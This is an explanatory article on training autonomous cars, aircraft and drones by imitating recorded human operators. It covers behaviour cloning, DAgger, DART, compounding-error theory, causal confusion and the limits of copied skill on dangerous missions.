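# Training autonomous vehicles and aircraft on recorded human driving and flying, and how well the skill transfers to dangerous missions

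## What does it mean to train a vehicle by copying its human operators?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a machine from recordings of an expert, such as a driver, pilot or drone operator. Engineers record the machine's sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment, then fit a rule, called a policy, that reproduces the person's choices. The policy takes sensor readings as input and outputs the next action. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University steered a van this way around 1990. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes later cases, including a quadrotor that flew down a forest trail after training on images from cameras worn by a hiker.

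Copying human operators is practical because few drivers could write down how they merge into heavy traffic, but almost any of them can do it while being recorded. However, a recording covers only the conditions the operator met, and dangerous missions tend to involve different ones.

### What a log holds

A demonstration is a recording that pairs each situation with the expert's response to it. *LeRobot goes to driving school* describes one example, Learning to Drive (L2D), an open data set from the Berlin company Yaak. Yaak fitted identical sensors to 60 electric cars at driving schools in 30 German cities and collected drives over three years. Six cameras cover the full circle around the car, a satellite receiver gives position and heading, and an inertial unit measures the car's motion. The car's data bus supplies speed, steering angle, accelerator and brake pedal positions, indicator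 and gear. Yaak keeps ten readings a second, so an hour of driving produces 36,000 rows, each with a situation (images, position, speed) and an action (wheel and pedals). An aircraft log would record stick, rudder pedals and throttle as the actions.

Time stamps matter because the instruments do not all take readings at the same instant. Yaak matches each camera image to one from the front-left camera within 20 milliseconds, and interpolates the speed readings. A car at 72 kilometres an hour covers 40 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. A larger mismatch would pair the driver's braking with an image taken before the reason for braking appeared or after it had gone.

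Who was driving also matters. L2D separates drives by instructors, each with more than 10,000 hours of teaching, from drives by learners with 10 to 50 hours. Yaak treats the instructors' drives as free of mistakes. Even professional drivers make mistakes, but all training by copying relies on a similar assumption, because the policy learns what good driving is only from its examples.

### Fitting a policy to the log

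Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the log as a long list of questions with known answers and trains a network to predict the answers. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the standard loss, the number that training tries to make small:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(s_i), a_i)

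Here s_i is the situation in row i, a_i is what the human did, and π_θ(s_i) is the policy's output, which depends on the network's adjustable weights θ. The function ℓ measures the difference between the two actions, and the formula averages it over all N rows. For continuous actions such as steering, ℓ is usually the squared error. If the human steers 4 degrees in one frame and the network steers 6, the error is 2 degrees and its square is 4. If two more frames have errors of 1 degree and 0, the average squared error over the three is (4 + 1 + 0)/3, about 1.7. Training adjusts the weights slightly to lower that average, and repeats this many times. For a choice among a few options, such as left, right or straight on, engineers use cross-entropy, which is higher when the network gives the human's choice a lower probability.

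The formula penalizes a steering error of two degrees towards the kerb as much as one of two degrees towards an oncoming lorry. An hour of empty motorway also counts 3,600 times as much as one second of emergency braking, unless someone reweights the data. And because the formula scores each frame separately, it ignores where a wrong answer would have taken the car. This lets errors compound, as small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations, and those lead to larger mistakes.

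### Controls, paths and aims

A policy can copy more than the human's steering angle. Copying controls ties the policy to the vehicle in the recordings, because turning the wheel 4 degrees sends a van and a small hatchback along different curves. Many systems copy the path instead. The action a_i is then a sequence of waypoints, the positions that the human's car passed through over the next few seconds, and a conventional controller computes the steering and pedal commands needed to follow them. The loss is the same, with errors measured in metres instead of degrees.

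It is also possible to infer what the person was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert was doing nearly the best possible thing by some unknown standard, and searches for that standard. Rahmani and colleagues write the search as

φ* = arg max_φ [ E_πE[r_φ] − max_π E_π[r_φ] ]

where r_φ is a candidate scoring rule (a reward function), the first term is the average score that the expert's behaviour earns under it, and the second is the best average score that any policy could earn. A good candidate leaves little or no gap between the two. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues set out, a program starts from a random policy, lets it act, estimates a reward from the difference between its behaviour and the expert's, trains a new policy on that reward, and goes round again until the behaviours are close.

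Inferring the operator's aims is the most promising approach for unfamiliar conditions, because a policy that has the goal can find a new way to reach it. But aims are also the hardest thing to learn from a recording. A driver who slows before a junction may be obeying a sign, keeping a passenger comfortable or saving fuel, and the recording fits all of these. Rahmani and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. The usual remedy, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. This solves the mathematical problem, but it cannot show that the driver acted for that reason.

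### Two methods that are not copying

Reinforcement learning needs no expert at all. The policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and training shifts it towards actions that brought more. The quantity to maximise is

J(θ) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

the expected sum of rewards r_t over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 100 for a collision three steps ahead counts as 72.9 now. Consequences therefore enter the sum directly, which they never do in the cloning loss. In the frame above, a cloned policy pays for steering 6 degrees where the human steered 4. Under reinforcement learning the disagreement costs nothing, and the 6 degrees are bad only if the car leaves its lane. The price is practice: Rahmani and colleagues put it at millions of interactions, most of them necessarily in simulation. Inverse reinforcement learning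 borrows this machinery for its inner loop, but its reward comes from a human's behaviour, where ordinary reinforcement learning has an engineer write the reward.

A recogniser is even further from copying an operator. It takes in video, then names objects such as lorries, cyclists and tanks and draws boxes around them. Its training data is labelled with what is in the picture, but not with what to do about it. Pasricha, in *Enabling AI Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, makes this distinction between L2D and data sets such as Waymo's, which are used mainly for detecting and tracking objects. A vehicle can contain a recogniser. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) compares single-network designs with modular ones, in which perception feeds separate modules for prediction, planning and control. Someone has to write or train each of those modules.

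Talk of drones that "learn from combat footage" can obscure this distinction. Thousands of hours of video can train a program to recognise objects very well without teaching it anything about flying, because the footage doesn't record how the pilot moved the stick. Imitation from recordings without actions is one of the five research areas that Zhang and colleagues survey, but a program trained this way has to compensate for the missing control inputs.

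### ALVINN

The classic early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which drove a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon. In 1989, Pomerleau reported in *ALVINN* that he first trained the network on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads rather than on human driving. The program that drew each picture also calculated the correct turn. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau also identified a problem with training on a human driver, because the network would need to see how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as how to stay there.

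Good drivers rarely show a network how to steer back to the middle of the road, because they rarely stray from the middle. Two years later, Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a solution. A person drove the van at about 4 miles an hour while the network trained. The network's input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and its target was the driver's current steering direction. Software shifted each image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to produce the view from a van that had strayed by up to 1.75 metres. It moved near parts of the picture more than distant ones to keep the perspective right.

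Each shifted picture needed a new steering label because the driver's own steering no longer fitted. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a companion paper by Pomerleau, explains that the correct steering is whatever brings the van to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead. If that point was 10 metres straight ahead and the shifted picture puts the van half a metre too far right, the point is now about 3 degrees to the left, so the label becomes a gentle left turn.

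Training on a long straight road could also make the network worse at handling curves, so ALVINN trained on a stored set of 200 road scenes. In each round, 15 new images replaced the ten that the network handled best and five others chosen at random. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes, it could drive on stretches of the road that were not in its training data, at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. In his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) reported a speed of 55 miles an hour and called artificial images of rare situations crucial to reliable performance.

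So ALVINN's ability to recover came from geometry rather than from the human driver. Of every 15 training images, one was labeled with the driver's steering and 14 with calculated steering. This worked because drifting sideways on a road is a simple error with a known correction. No comparable formula gives the right response to a skid on ice or a stall in turbulence.

One ALVINN network also provided an early example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. It had learned to drive a dirt road with a ditch on the right. When Pomerleau sent the van back the other way, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. His analysis of the network's internal units showed that it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left, because the road's edges were faint.

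### From recording to road

Modern projects involve more than recording five minutes of driving. After recording, engineers filter the data. Raw logs aren't labeled with what the driver was doing, so Yaak matches each satellite positioning trace to a map to find the roundabouts, level crossings and stop signs, then selects episodes by task. Engineers must also decide at this stage whether to drop clumsy drives or keep them with a label. Filtering too strictly removes examples of drivers recovering from mistakes, which ALVINN's makers had to create artificially.

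The easiest way to check a trained policy is an open-loop test. Engineers keep some recordings out of training, run the policy on each frame of them and measure how much its output differs from the human's action. The policy never controls the car, so even if its steering would have carried the car towards the verge, the next frame still shows the car in mid-lane, where the human kept it.

In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it encounters next, so a drift persists until something corrects it. These tests usually start in a simulator. Simulators can produce practically unlimited driving data, yet *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that imitation policies still struggle to drive robustly in closed-loop simulation, which is a reason not to rely on more data alone.

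The model then controls a real vehicle while a person stands by to take over. Yaak invited outside developers to submit models for its driving-school cars from summer 2025, with a safety driver on board and a choice of tasks such as roundabouts or parking. Once a vehicle is deployed, the supervisor is either further away or no longer there, and failures in service are added to the log as new training data.

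Developers deploy a vehicle for an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speed, in which they say it is meant to work. The training data does not necessarily cover all of these conditions. For example, a company may declare its cars fit for rain based on recordings that contain mostly drizzle.

### What makes a mission dangerous for a copied skill

A deadly mission can still suit a copied policy if operators have recorded it hundreds of times under the conditions that will hold next time. Apart from the danger to people nearby, four features of a mission make copying itself unreliable. Each weakens a particular step between recording the operators and deploying the vehicle.

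Rahmani and colleagues note that expert data is typically unavailable for the unusual cases that matter most for safety. A pilot may fly for a whole career without an engine fire, so a policy trained on recordings of such pilots has almost nothing to copy when one breaks out. Artificial examples can fill this gap only when somebody already knows what the vehicle should do.

The last step, turning failures into training data, works less well when mistakes are irreversible. At 4 miles an hour, there is time to brake after a bad steering command, review the recording and try again. Flying a drone into a mast destroys the drone and provides only one training example. If a mistake kills someone, improving the next version does not make up for the death.

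An opponent undermines the assumption that past recordings describe the future because, unlike fog, an opponent can adapt to a policy's weaknesses. Soldiers who notice that a drone loses track of vehicles against dark foliage will park under dark foliage, and will jam whichever radio band its operators relied on last month. They create distribution shift deliberately, where the policy is weakest. A good score on earlier missions may even help predict where the policy will become outdated, since it shows which tactics the opponent has reason to abandon.

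The remaining feature is that nobody can take over. Systems at Levels 4 and 5, the top two levels on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, do the whole driving task without needing to hand over to a person. A robotaxi in difficulty can often stop and wait for help, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a remote pilot cannot take control of a drone when its radio link is jammed. Supervised trials are weaker evidence about such flights than you might expect from their mileage, because they measure the policy together with the person who was ready to correct it.

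## Why do small copying errors grow once the machine is in control?

A cloned policy learns from situations that its expert's actions produced, but once it has control, its own actions affect what it sees next. If it steers a little wide in a bend, the next camera image shows the road from a position that the expert's car seldom or never occupied. The policy has little or no training data from there, so its errors start to compound. Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem, since a program that sorts photographs, for example, can mislabel one without changing the next.

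*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the upper bound on how much worse a clone performs than the human it copies grows with the square of the task's length.

### How the errors add up

Suppose a task takes T steps, and at each step the policy has probability ε of choosing a different action from the expert in situations from the expert's own runs. Each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the vehicle is off the road and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, the vehicle never recovers from a single wrong action, and every remaining step gets a penalty of 1.

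The probability that the first error has happened by step t is at most εt. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

ε + 2ε + 3ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2

which is never more than εT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, π is the copy and π* is the expert. If the policy instead recovers at once from every error, each error costs one step and the expected total is only εT.

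With ε = 0.001, or one wrong action in a thousand, the expected numbers of bad steps are:

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one error | Bad steps if the policy never recovers | Bad steps if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 9,001 | 10 |

At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps is 100 seconds of driving. A policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time on recordings could spend more than a third of that time in trouble. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 makes the task ten times longer but the expected number of bad steps 75 times larger. Another tenfold increase in length would multiply the bad steps by a smaller factor, but only because they can't exceed the total number of steps.

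The squared growth allowed by the proof can actually occur. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen (2006) whose formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000 for the same ε. These numbers are slightly lower than those in the table because a second error can sometimes cancel the first.

Most vehicles fall somewhere between never recovering and recovering at once. Ross and colleagues cover the middle ground with a quantity u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Their bound is then

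J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof uses a series of drives in which the policy controls the first steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step, which happens with probability ε and adds at most u bad steps. Making this move T times, once for each step of the drive, replaces the expert entirely, so the policy adds at most uTε bad steps on average. If correcting a mistake takes two seconds, or 20 steps, then u is 20, and a 1,000-step drive with ε = 0.001 has an average of at most about 20 bad steps.

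This bound is much better, but ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself brings about, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert. A clone that errs once in a thousand frames on the recordings may err once in twenty when it is half out of its lane.

The other condition is that u stays small. An expert can undo most slips on a wide, empty road in a few seconds. But a drone's collision with a mast is irreversible, so u is then about as large as the number of steps left in the mission, and uTε is again on the order of T²ε. Developers can only make such mistakes rarer. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that in this worst case their earlier remedy, which trains on situations the policy has produced, would be no better than ordinary cloning.

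### DAgger

What a clone lacks is examples of what the expert would do in the places where the clone ends up. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' method for collecting them:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recording, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The policy drives, and a computer records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert states what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
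4. Engineers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In step 2 the expert can also share control. At each moment in round i, the computer follows the expert with probability β_i and the policy otherwise, and β_i shrinks over the rounds. This keeps the early rounds from collecting too much data from situations that only a very poor policy would reach.

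Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a human expert steering. The kart ran at a fixed speed on a track floating in space and could fall off at any point. The policy was a linear formula that converted an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels into a joystick position five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples.

Ordinary cloning did not improve as the expert recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained hardly any recoveries. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which hands control over gradually by mixing many policies, the car still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds and did not fall off at all after 15.

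In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its data had no example of what to do when pressed against one. A clone that ended up in that position often stayed stuck. DAgger's later rounds included that situation, labeled with the correct buttons. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where each predicted letter affects only a small part of the next input, and character accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. DAgger helps most when a policy's actions strongly affect the situations it faces next, as they do in any vehicle.

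DAgger also comes with a guarantee. In each round the current policy determines the situations, and training then picks the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. For suitable loss functions, the average loss of this procedure approaches that of the best single policy that anyone could have picked with hindsight. Learning theorists call that property "no regret". If the best policy in hindsight has a loss of ε_N, then after a number of rounds roughly in proportion to uT, at least one policy in the series satisfies

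J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with T.

A good deal has to be true for this to hold:

- The expert must be able to give the right answer in any situation, including ones no competent driver would have got into.
- One policy must be able to fit all those answers. If the expert relies on something the camera doesn't show, ε_N stays high however many rounds there are.
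- The loss must be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The kart's linear formula meets this condition, but deep networks generally do not.
- Each round must supply unlimited driving. With a handful of runs per round, the basic version of the proof needs a number of rounds that grows with T².

The theorem helps explain why DAgger works, but it is less useful for estimating how many rounds a project needs. A lap of the kart track took about 1,000 steps, which would suggest roughly a thousand rounds, but 15 were enough.

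### Collecting mistakes from a real vehicle

Trying this with a real car or aircraft is harder. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists three drawbacks: corrections are tedious for people to provide, the robot may visit dangerous situations during training, and retraining after every round takes a lot of computing. Computing has become cheaper since, but *Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) still gives manual labelling as the reason DAgger scales poorly for driving. It trains a path predictor on the results of the predictor's own errors, without new labels.

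The labels may also be poor. While the policy drives, the expert's steering wheel is connected only to the recorder. Drivers normally turn the wheel, feel the car respond and adjust. Here, a person who sees the car drift right may turn left, notice that nothing happens and turn further. The log then records a much sharper correction than the same person would make in a car that responded. This is inferred from how people steer, not measured, but Laskey and colleagues cite earlier work in which human supervisors found it hard to correct a robot this way.

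The danger is harder to avoid, because DAgger learns from the policy's mistakes and somebody has to let the policy make them. No operator will let a half-trained policy land a real aircraft to find out how it goes wrong. A safety pilot who takes over early prevents the crash, but then the data doesn't show what would have happened next. Laskey and colleagues describe a compromise by Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho, who trained a classifier to predict when the policy was about to err and to hand control to the supervisor in time, though a person still has to do the labelling.

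Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because its policy needs somewhere to act during training. Zhang and colleagues note that its policies are often more robust than cloned ones, because they learn from situations their own actions create. Developers mostly train them in simulators or on small drones that they can afford to crash, and researchers have applied DAgger to flight among trees.

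### Disturbing the expert instead

Laskey and colleagues propose DART, a method that keeps the expert in control throughout the demonstration while a computer adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands. In a car, the computer might nudge the steering by a degree or two at random moments while the driver keeps to the lane. The car strays a little, the driver brings it back, and the log pairs each stray position with the action the driver intended, so nobody has to label the data afterwards. ALVINN's shifted camera images served the same purpose, but its software had to calculate the corrections that a person performs in DART.

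The size of the disturbance matters. Ideally it would match the errors that the finished policy will make, so that the demonstrations cover the places where the policy will go. But nobody knows those errors until the policy exists. DART gets round this in stages. The expert gives some demonstrations, engineers train a provisional policy on them, and a program measures how far its actions differ from the expert's. For disturbances drawn from a bell curve, the best estimate of their spread is the average

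Σ = (1/T) E[ Σ_t (π̂(x_t) − π*(x_t)) (π̂(x_t) − π*(x_t))ᵀ ]

where π̂ is the provisional policy and x_t is the situation at step t. The matrix Σ on the left records how large the errors are in each control and which ones occur together. If the policy tends to steer too far while braking too little, the disturbances will do so as well. The program then scales Σ to the error it expects of the final policy, and the expert records more demonstrations with the new disturbances.

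Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated walking and running robots, with a trained program as the expert. DART matched DAgger on all four. On the most complex, a humanoid, DART's disturbances lowered the expert's score by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training scored more than 80% below the expert. These drops roughly measure how much bad behaviour each method produces while training a good policy. Disturbances of an arbitrary fixed size did poorly and led to unsafe policies.

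Four people then taught a real robot arm to reach a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. From 40 demonstrations each, the robot succeeded 49% of the time after ordinary cloning and 79% with DART. When the experimenters doubled the scale of the disturbances, success fell to 72%, perhaps because the people found it harder to demonstrate well. The theory behind DART assumes that disturbances don't affect the expert's judgement, an assumption that looked doubtful even in this test with four people.

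Yadav and colleagues object that methods of this kind can generate states that no vehicle could physically reach. The objection is fair for software that edits a car's recorded position, but less convincing for DART as Laskey and colleagues describe it, because the disturbance passes through the controls and the robot actually travels to each state. A more serious limit is that small disturbances teach small recoveries. If a computer jogs the stick while a pilot flies straight and level, the policy will learn to hold straight and level flight, but the log will contain no recovery from a spin.

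### Does a longer task always make things worse?

For years, the T² bound was the standard explanation of why cloning fails. Two recent lines of theory have complicated that explanation, and they appear at first to contradict each other.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises a hopeful result from 2024, which showed that the length of the task may do no harm if a policy trains with the log loss, also called cross-entropy.

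This is possible because neither factor in the T² bound has to grow with T. The bound multiplies the chance that a run goes wrong, up to εT, by the penalty for a ruined run, up to T. If the penalty is 1 however long the run lasts, as when all that matters is whether the vehicle arrived, the second factor is constant. The first can stay level too, because demonstrations that are twice as long contain twice as many rows, and if one fixed rule explains all of them, the error per step, ε, falls by about half. This assumes that the network can represent the expert's rule, and that training can make the policy's choices match the expert's exactly almost all of the time.

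Exact matching is a reasonable standard for chess moves or words, but not for steering angles. If the expert steers 4 degrees and the policy steers 4.001, the difference counts as a full error under the theorem, and a network that outputs a continuous number will nearly always be off by some tiny amount. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple case in which n examples reduce the average size of the error to about 1/n, but the probability of not matching exactly, ε, stays at 1, which makes the T² bound useless. Engineers can round the angles to a fixed set of values, but then the rounding errors can compound.

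For continuous controls, they prove something much worse than a square. They construct a family of control problems in which the vehicle is exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly by itself, both when left alone and under the expert's control. The expert is smooth and consistent. A policy can copy this expert with a small average error ε_n from n demonstrations, and yet for any method that returns a smooth policy, there is a problem in the family on which the error in use is at least

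C × 1.05^T × ε_n

up to a fixed ceiling, where C is a constant. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. It makes no difference whether the method is behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from stored data, so long as it has only the recordings to work with and any randomness in the policy is the same in every situation.

The proof depends on the learner not knowing exactly how the vehicle responds. For example, if a driver reverses a car and trailer in a straight line and hardly turns the wheel, the recording looks much like one of a car without a trailer. But once the vehicle drifts, the driver must first turn the wheel in the opposite direction from the one they would use without a trailer.

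A simplified example from the paper puts this into numbers. Let x be the distance from the centre line, u the control, and suppose that

x_{t+1} = ±1.1 x_t + u_t

where the recordings don't reveal whether the sign is plus or minus. Close to the line, a smooth policy acts like u = kx for some number k. Choosing k = −1.1 cancels the drift perfectly if the sign is plus. If it is minus, each step multiplies the distance by 2.2, and one centimetre becomes about 52 centimetres in five steps. No single value of k is safe for both signs. In this small example the vehicle would also drift off if left alone. The full proof uses more dimensions, so that the vehicle would settle down without any control and only the attempt to copy the expert destabilises it.

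Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their construction. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out recordings fell, but its error in use rose. Random controls did better than every trained policy because the effects of random errors fade in a stable system, whereas the trained policies' errors built on one another.

Two techniques now common in robotics reduced the problem. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually refining random noise, did better than plain cloning. Adding action chunking, in which the policy carries out four or eight actions before using new observations, removed the exponential growth in these tests. On a road, however, a car making ten decisions a second with chunks of eight actions could go 0.8 seconds without reacting to a child who steps off the kerb.

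These theorems describe the worst case, in systems designed to be difficult. They don't show that any particular car behaves this way, and the 2024 result remains correct for discrete choices. The two results use different definitions of error. Because steering and throttle are continuous, the assumptions of Simchowitz and colleagues fit a vehicle more closely.

Some aircraft are also unstable without active control, and for such systems the paper's lower bound grows as 2^T for any policy, including chunked and random ones. A multirotor drone, for example, tips over without constant corrections to its motors. This is a good reason to leave the stabilising to a conventional autopilot and copy only the pilot's path or heading, so that the learned policy controls a system that is already stable.

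One theorem supports the idea behind DART. If the expert keeps the vehicle stable and the recorded situations smoothly cover a region at every step, rather than a thin line, the extra error from plain cloning grows only in proportion to T. Randomly disturbing the controls is one way to get that spread. A fleet of ordinary drivers who wander in their lanes probably also provides some of it, and more than a very precise pilot would.

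The recordings have to include the situations where the policy will go wrong, but on a dangerous mission operators avoid those situations. A driver can safely weave across an empty lane to record how to recover, but a pilot flying under a power line can't vary the height by a few metres to do the same.

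## Why can a copy look perfect on recordings and still crash?

A cloned policy can match its expert on nearly every frame of a recording without having learned to drive. Many things in a recording change along with the expert's actions, and the policy learns to rely on whichever predicts those actions best. Relying on a cue that predicts the expert's action but doesn't cause it is called shortcut learning. ALVINN, for example, relied on the ditch beside its dirt road. Compounding error takes time to build up from small mistakes, but a policy with a bad shortcut can fail within seconds, and its score on held-out recordings doesn't reveal this risk.

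### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, a thought experiment in which two identical networks are trained on the same drives. The first receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's braking well on the recordings. On the road, the first network brakes only when the light is on, but the light comes on only when the network brakes, so it doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The second has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives well.

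The light predicts the right action only while a competent person is working the pedals, because once the policy takes over, the light shows only what the policy has just done.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control tasks and video games. In Pong, they trained one policy on the original frames and another on frames with the player's previous move printed on them. The second policy predicted held-out moves better but scored worse when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in Grand Theft Auto V. Policies that received the car's recent path fitted held-out driving better than policies without it, but they covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the ratio is rough.

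### The copycat problem

Engineers can cover a dashboard light, but it is harder to hide what the vehicle was doing a moment ago. Several recent camera images can show the policy how fast the car in front is moving, which one image can't, but they also reveal the driver's last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting copycat problem, in which the policy learns to repeat the previous action instead of choosing the next one.

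Their example is a car waiting at a red light. If the driver brakes for 30 seconds and then accelerates for 10, a log with ten rows a second has 400 rows. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets 399 of them right, or 99.75%. It is wrong only when the light turns green. In an open-loop test, this error barely lowers the score, because the next row supplies the driver's real action and the policy is right again. If the policy controlled the car, it would keep repeating its own braking and never leave the light.

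Testing on more recordings of the same kind doesn't expose the problem, because they contain the same pattern. Wen and colleagues point out that adding past observations improves the fit to held-out demonstrations even when it makes the policy perform worse, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense.

To test directly whether clones copy earlier actions, researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, using runs by experts and their clones on six simulated robots. The clones' actions were more predictable than the experts' for all six robots. For a one-legged hopper, the prediction error was eight times lower for the clone than for the expert. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts also tended to perform worse, and some clones controlling a running robot never started to move.

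A policy that copies human driving can learn a misleading link between a car's speed and whether to accelerate. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The inputs were a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn right". Speed helps determine whether the car should brake. But in the recordings, a stationary car was almost always still stationary a moment later, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The cloned cars stopped too much and had difficulty restarting. The paper calls this the inertia problem.

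### Aero-VPA

A car that keeps repeating its last command may just block a junction, but a drone with this fault will eventually hit something. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) reports a simulated example and tests the cause in unusual detail.

The expert was a planning program with a map of every tree. It is called a privileged expert because it has information the trained policy lacks. It planned smooth routes through 200 computer-generated forests, with speed limits of 3, 5 or 7 metres a second, and produced about 5.5 million frames of colour and depth images with matching commands. The policy had to reproduce the expert's velocity and turning commands, while a conventional autopilot controlled the motors. The policy's inputs were images from a forward camera with a 73-degree view, the position of the next waypoint, and the drone's state, including its measured velocity and the last command sent.

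In each test mission, the drone climbed to 2.5 metres and had to visit three to six waypoints, 10 to 40 metres apart, within a time limit. The test forests were new. A mission counted as a collision if the drone's centre came within 35 centimetres of a trunk.

On 5,000 held-out frames of expert flight, the cloned policy's median error was 0.02 metres a second, and it chose the same type of manoeuvre as the expert 98% of the time. Yet it completed none of its 60 missions. It hit trees in 42% of them and the ground in 10%, and ran out of time in the rest. Two other cloned versions also completed none of their 60. One, with a different image-processing stage, crashed in 83%. The other, which didn't receive the previous command, crashed in 70%, mostly into the ground.

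Lee found the cause by swapping inputs between frames. The policy based each command almost entirely on the previous one. Replacing the previous command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 metres a second, while replacing the image or the waypoint changed it by only 0.01.

Each of the expert's commands is within about 0.02 metres a second of the one before, so a rule that repeated the last command, without a camera, would have scored about as well as the trained network. The 60 missions took place before Lee fixed a start-up delay, but that delay affected only the first mission in each of 12 forests, so it can't have caused the other 48 failures.

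Lee then ran three rounds of DAgger, with 201 missions in each. The planner labelled every situation the drone reached and took over when it was in danger. The success rate of these supervised flights rose from 74% to 83% and then 94%, but the planner was flying between a third and a half of the time. On 180 test missions without the planner's help, the policy trained on one round succeeded in 21% and the policy trained on two rounds in 13%. Four variants trained on all three rounds succeeded in 11% to 16%. All six policies crashed in more than 70% of their missions.

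The variants were attempts to stop the copying. Here are the results for policies with a reported error on the held-out expert frames:

| Training | Median error on expert frames (m/s) | Missions completed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all inputs | 0.02 | 0 of 60 |
| Cloning, last command withheld | 0.04 | 0 of 60 |
| Three DAgger rounds, more weight on frames where the command changes | 0.03 | 28 of 180 |
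| Three DAgger rounds, last command and velocity hidden in half the frames | 0.04 | 28 of 180 |
| Three DAgger rounds, last command and velocity always withheld | 0.31 | 24 of 180 |

The last policy completed 24 missions and plain cloning completed none, even though the last policy's error on recordings (its open-loop error) was about 15 times as large. Anyone choosing between the two by open-loop error would have picked plain cloning.

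DAgger's poor results may partly come from the expert planner's privileged view. On its own flights, the planner headed in a direction where the camera had no usable depth reading in only 3.7% of frames. In the situations the policy reached after one round, this rose to 34%. In those cases, the current image didn't show whether the planner's chosen direction was clear, which weakens DAgger's guarantee.

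The largest improvement came from a shield, a hand-written safety program that sits between the policy and the autopilot. It stores 15 seconds of depth readings, removes motion towards nearby obstacles, limits speed in directions the camera can't see, and backs the drone away when it gets too close. With the shield, the best policy's success rate rose from 21% to 52% and its crash rate fell from 72% to 22%, but the share of missions that ran out of time rose from 3% to 23%. The other five policies gained about as much.

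It isn't clear how much the learned policy contributes to that 52%, because Lee has not yet tried the shield with a simple program that flies straight towards the next waypoint. The forests had only vertical trunks and no wind, the drone averaged little more than 1 metre a second, and each variant was trained only once. The swap tests are convincing evidence of copying, but the success rates could be quite different elsewhere.

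### A car that drove for hours

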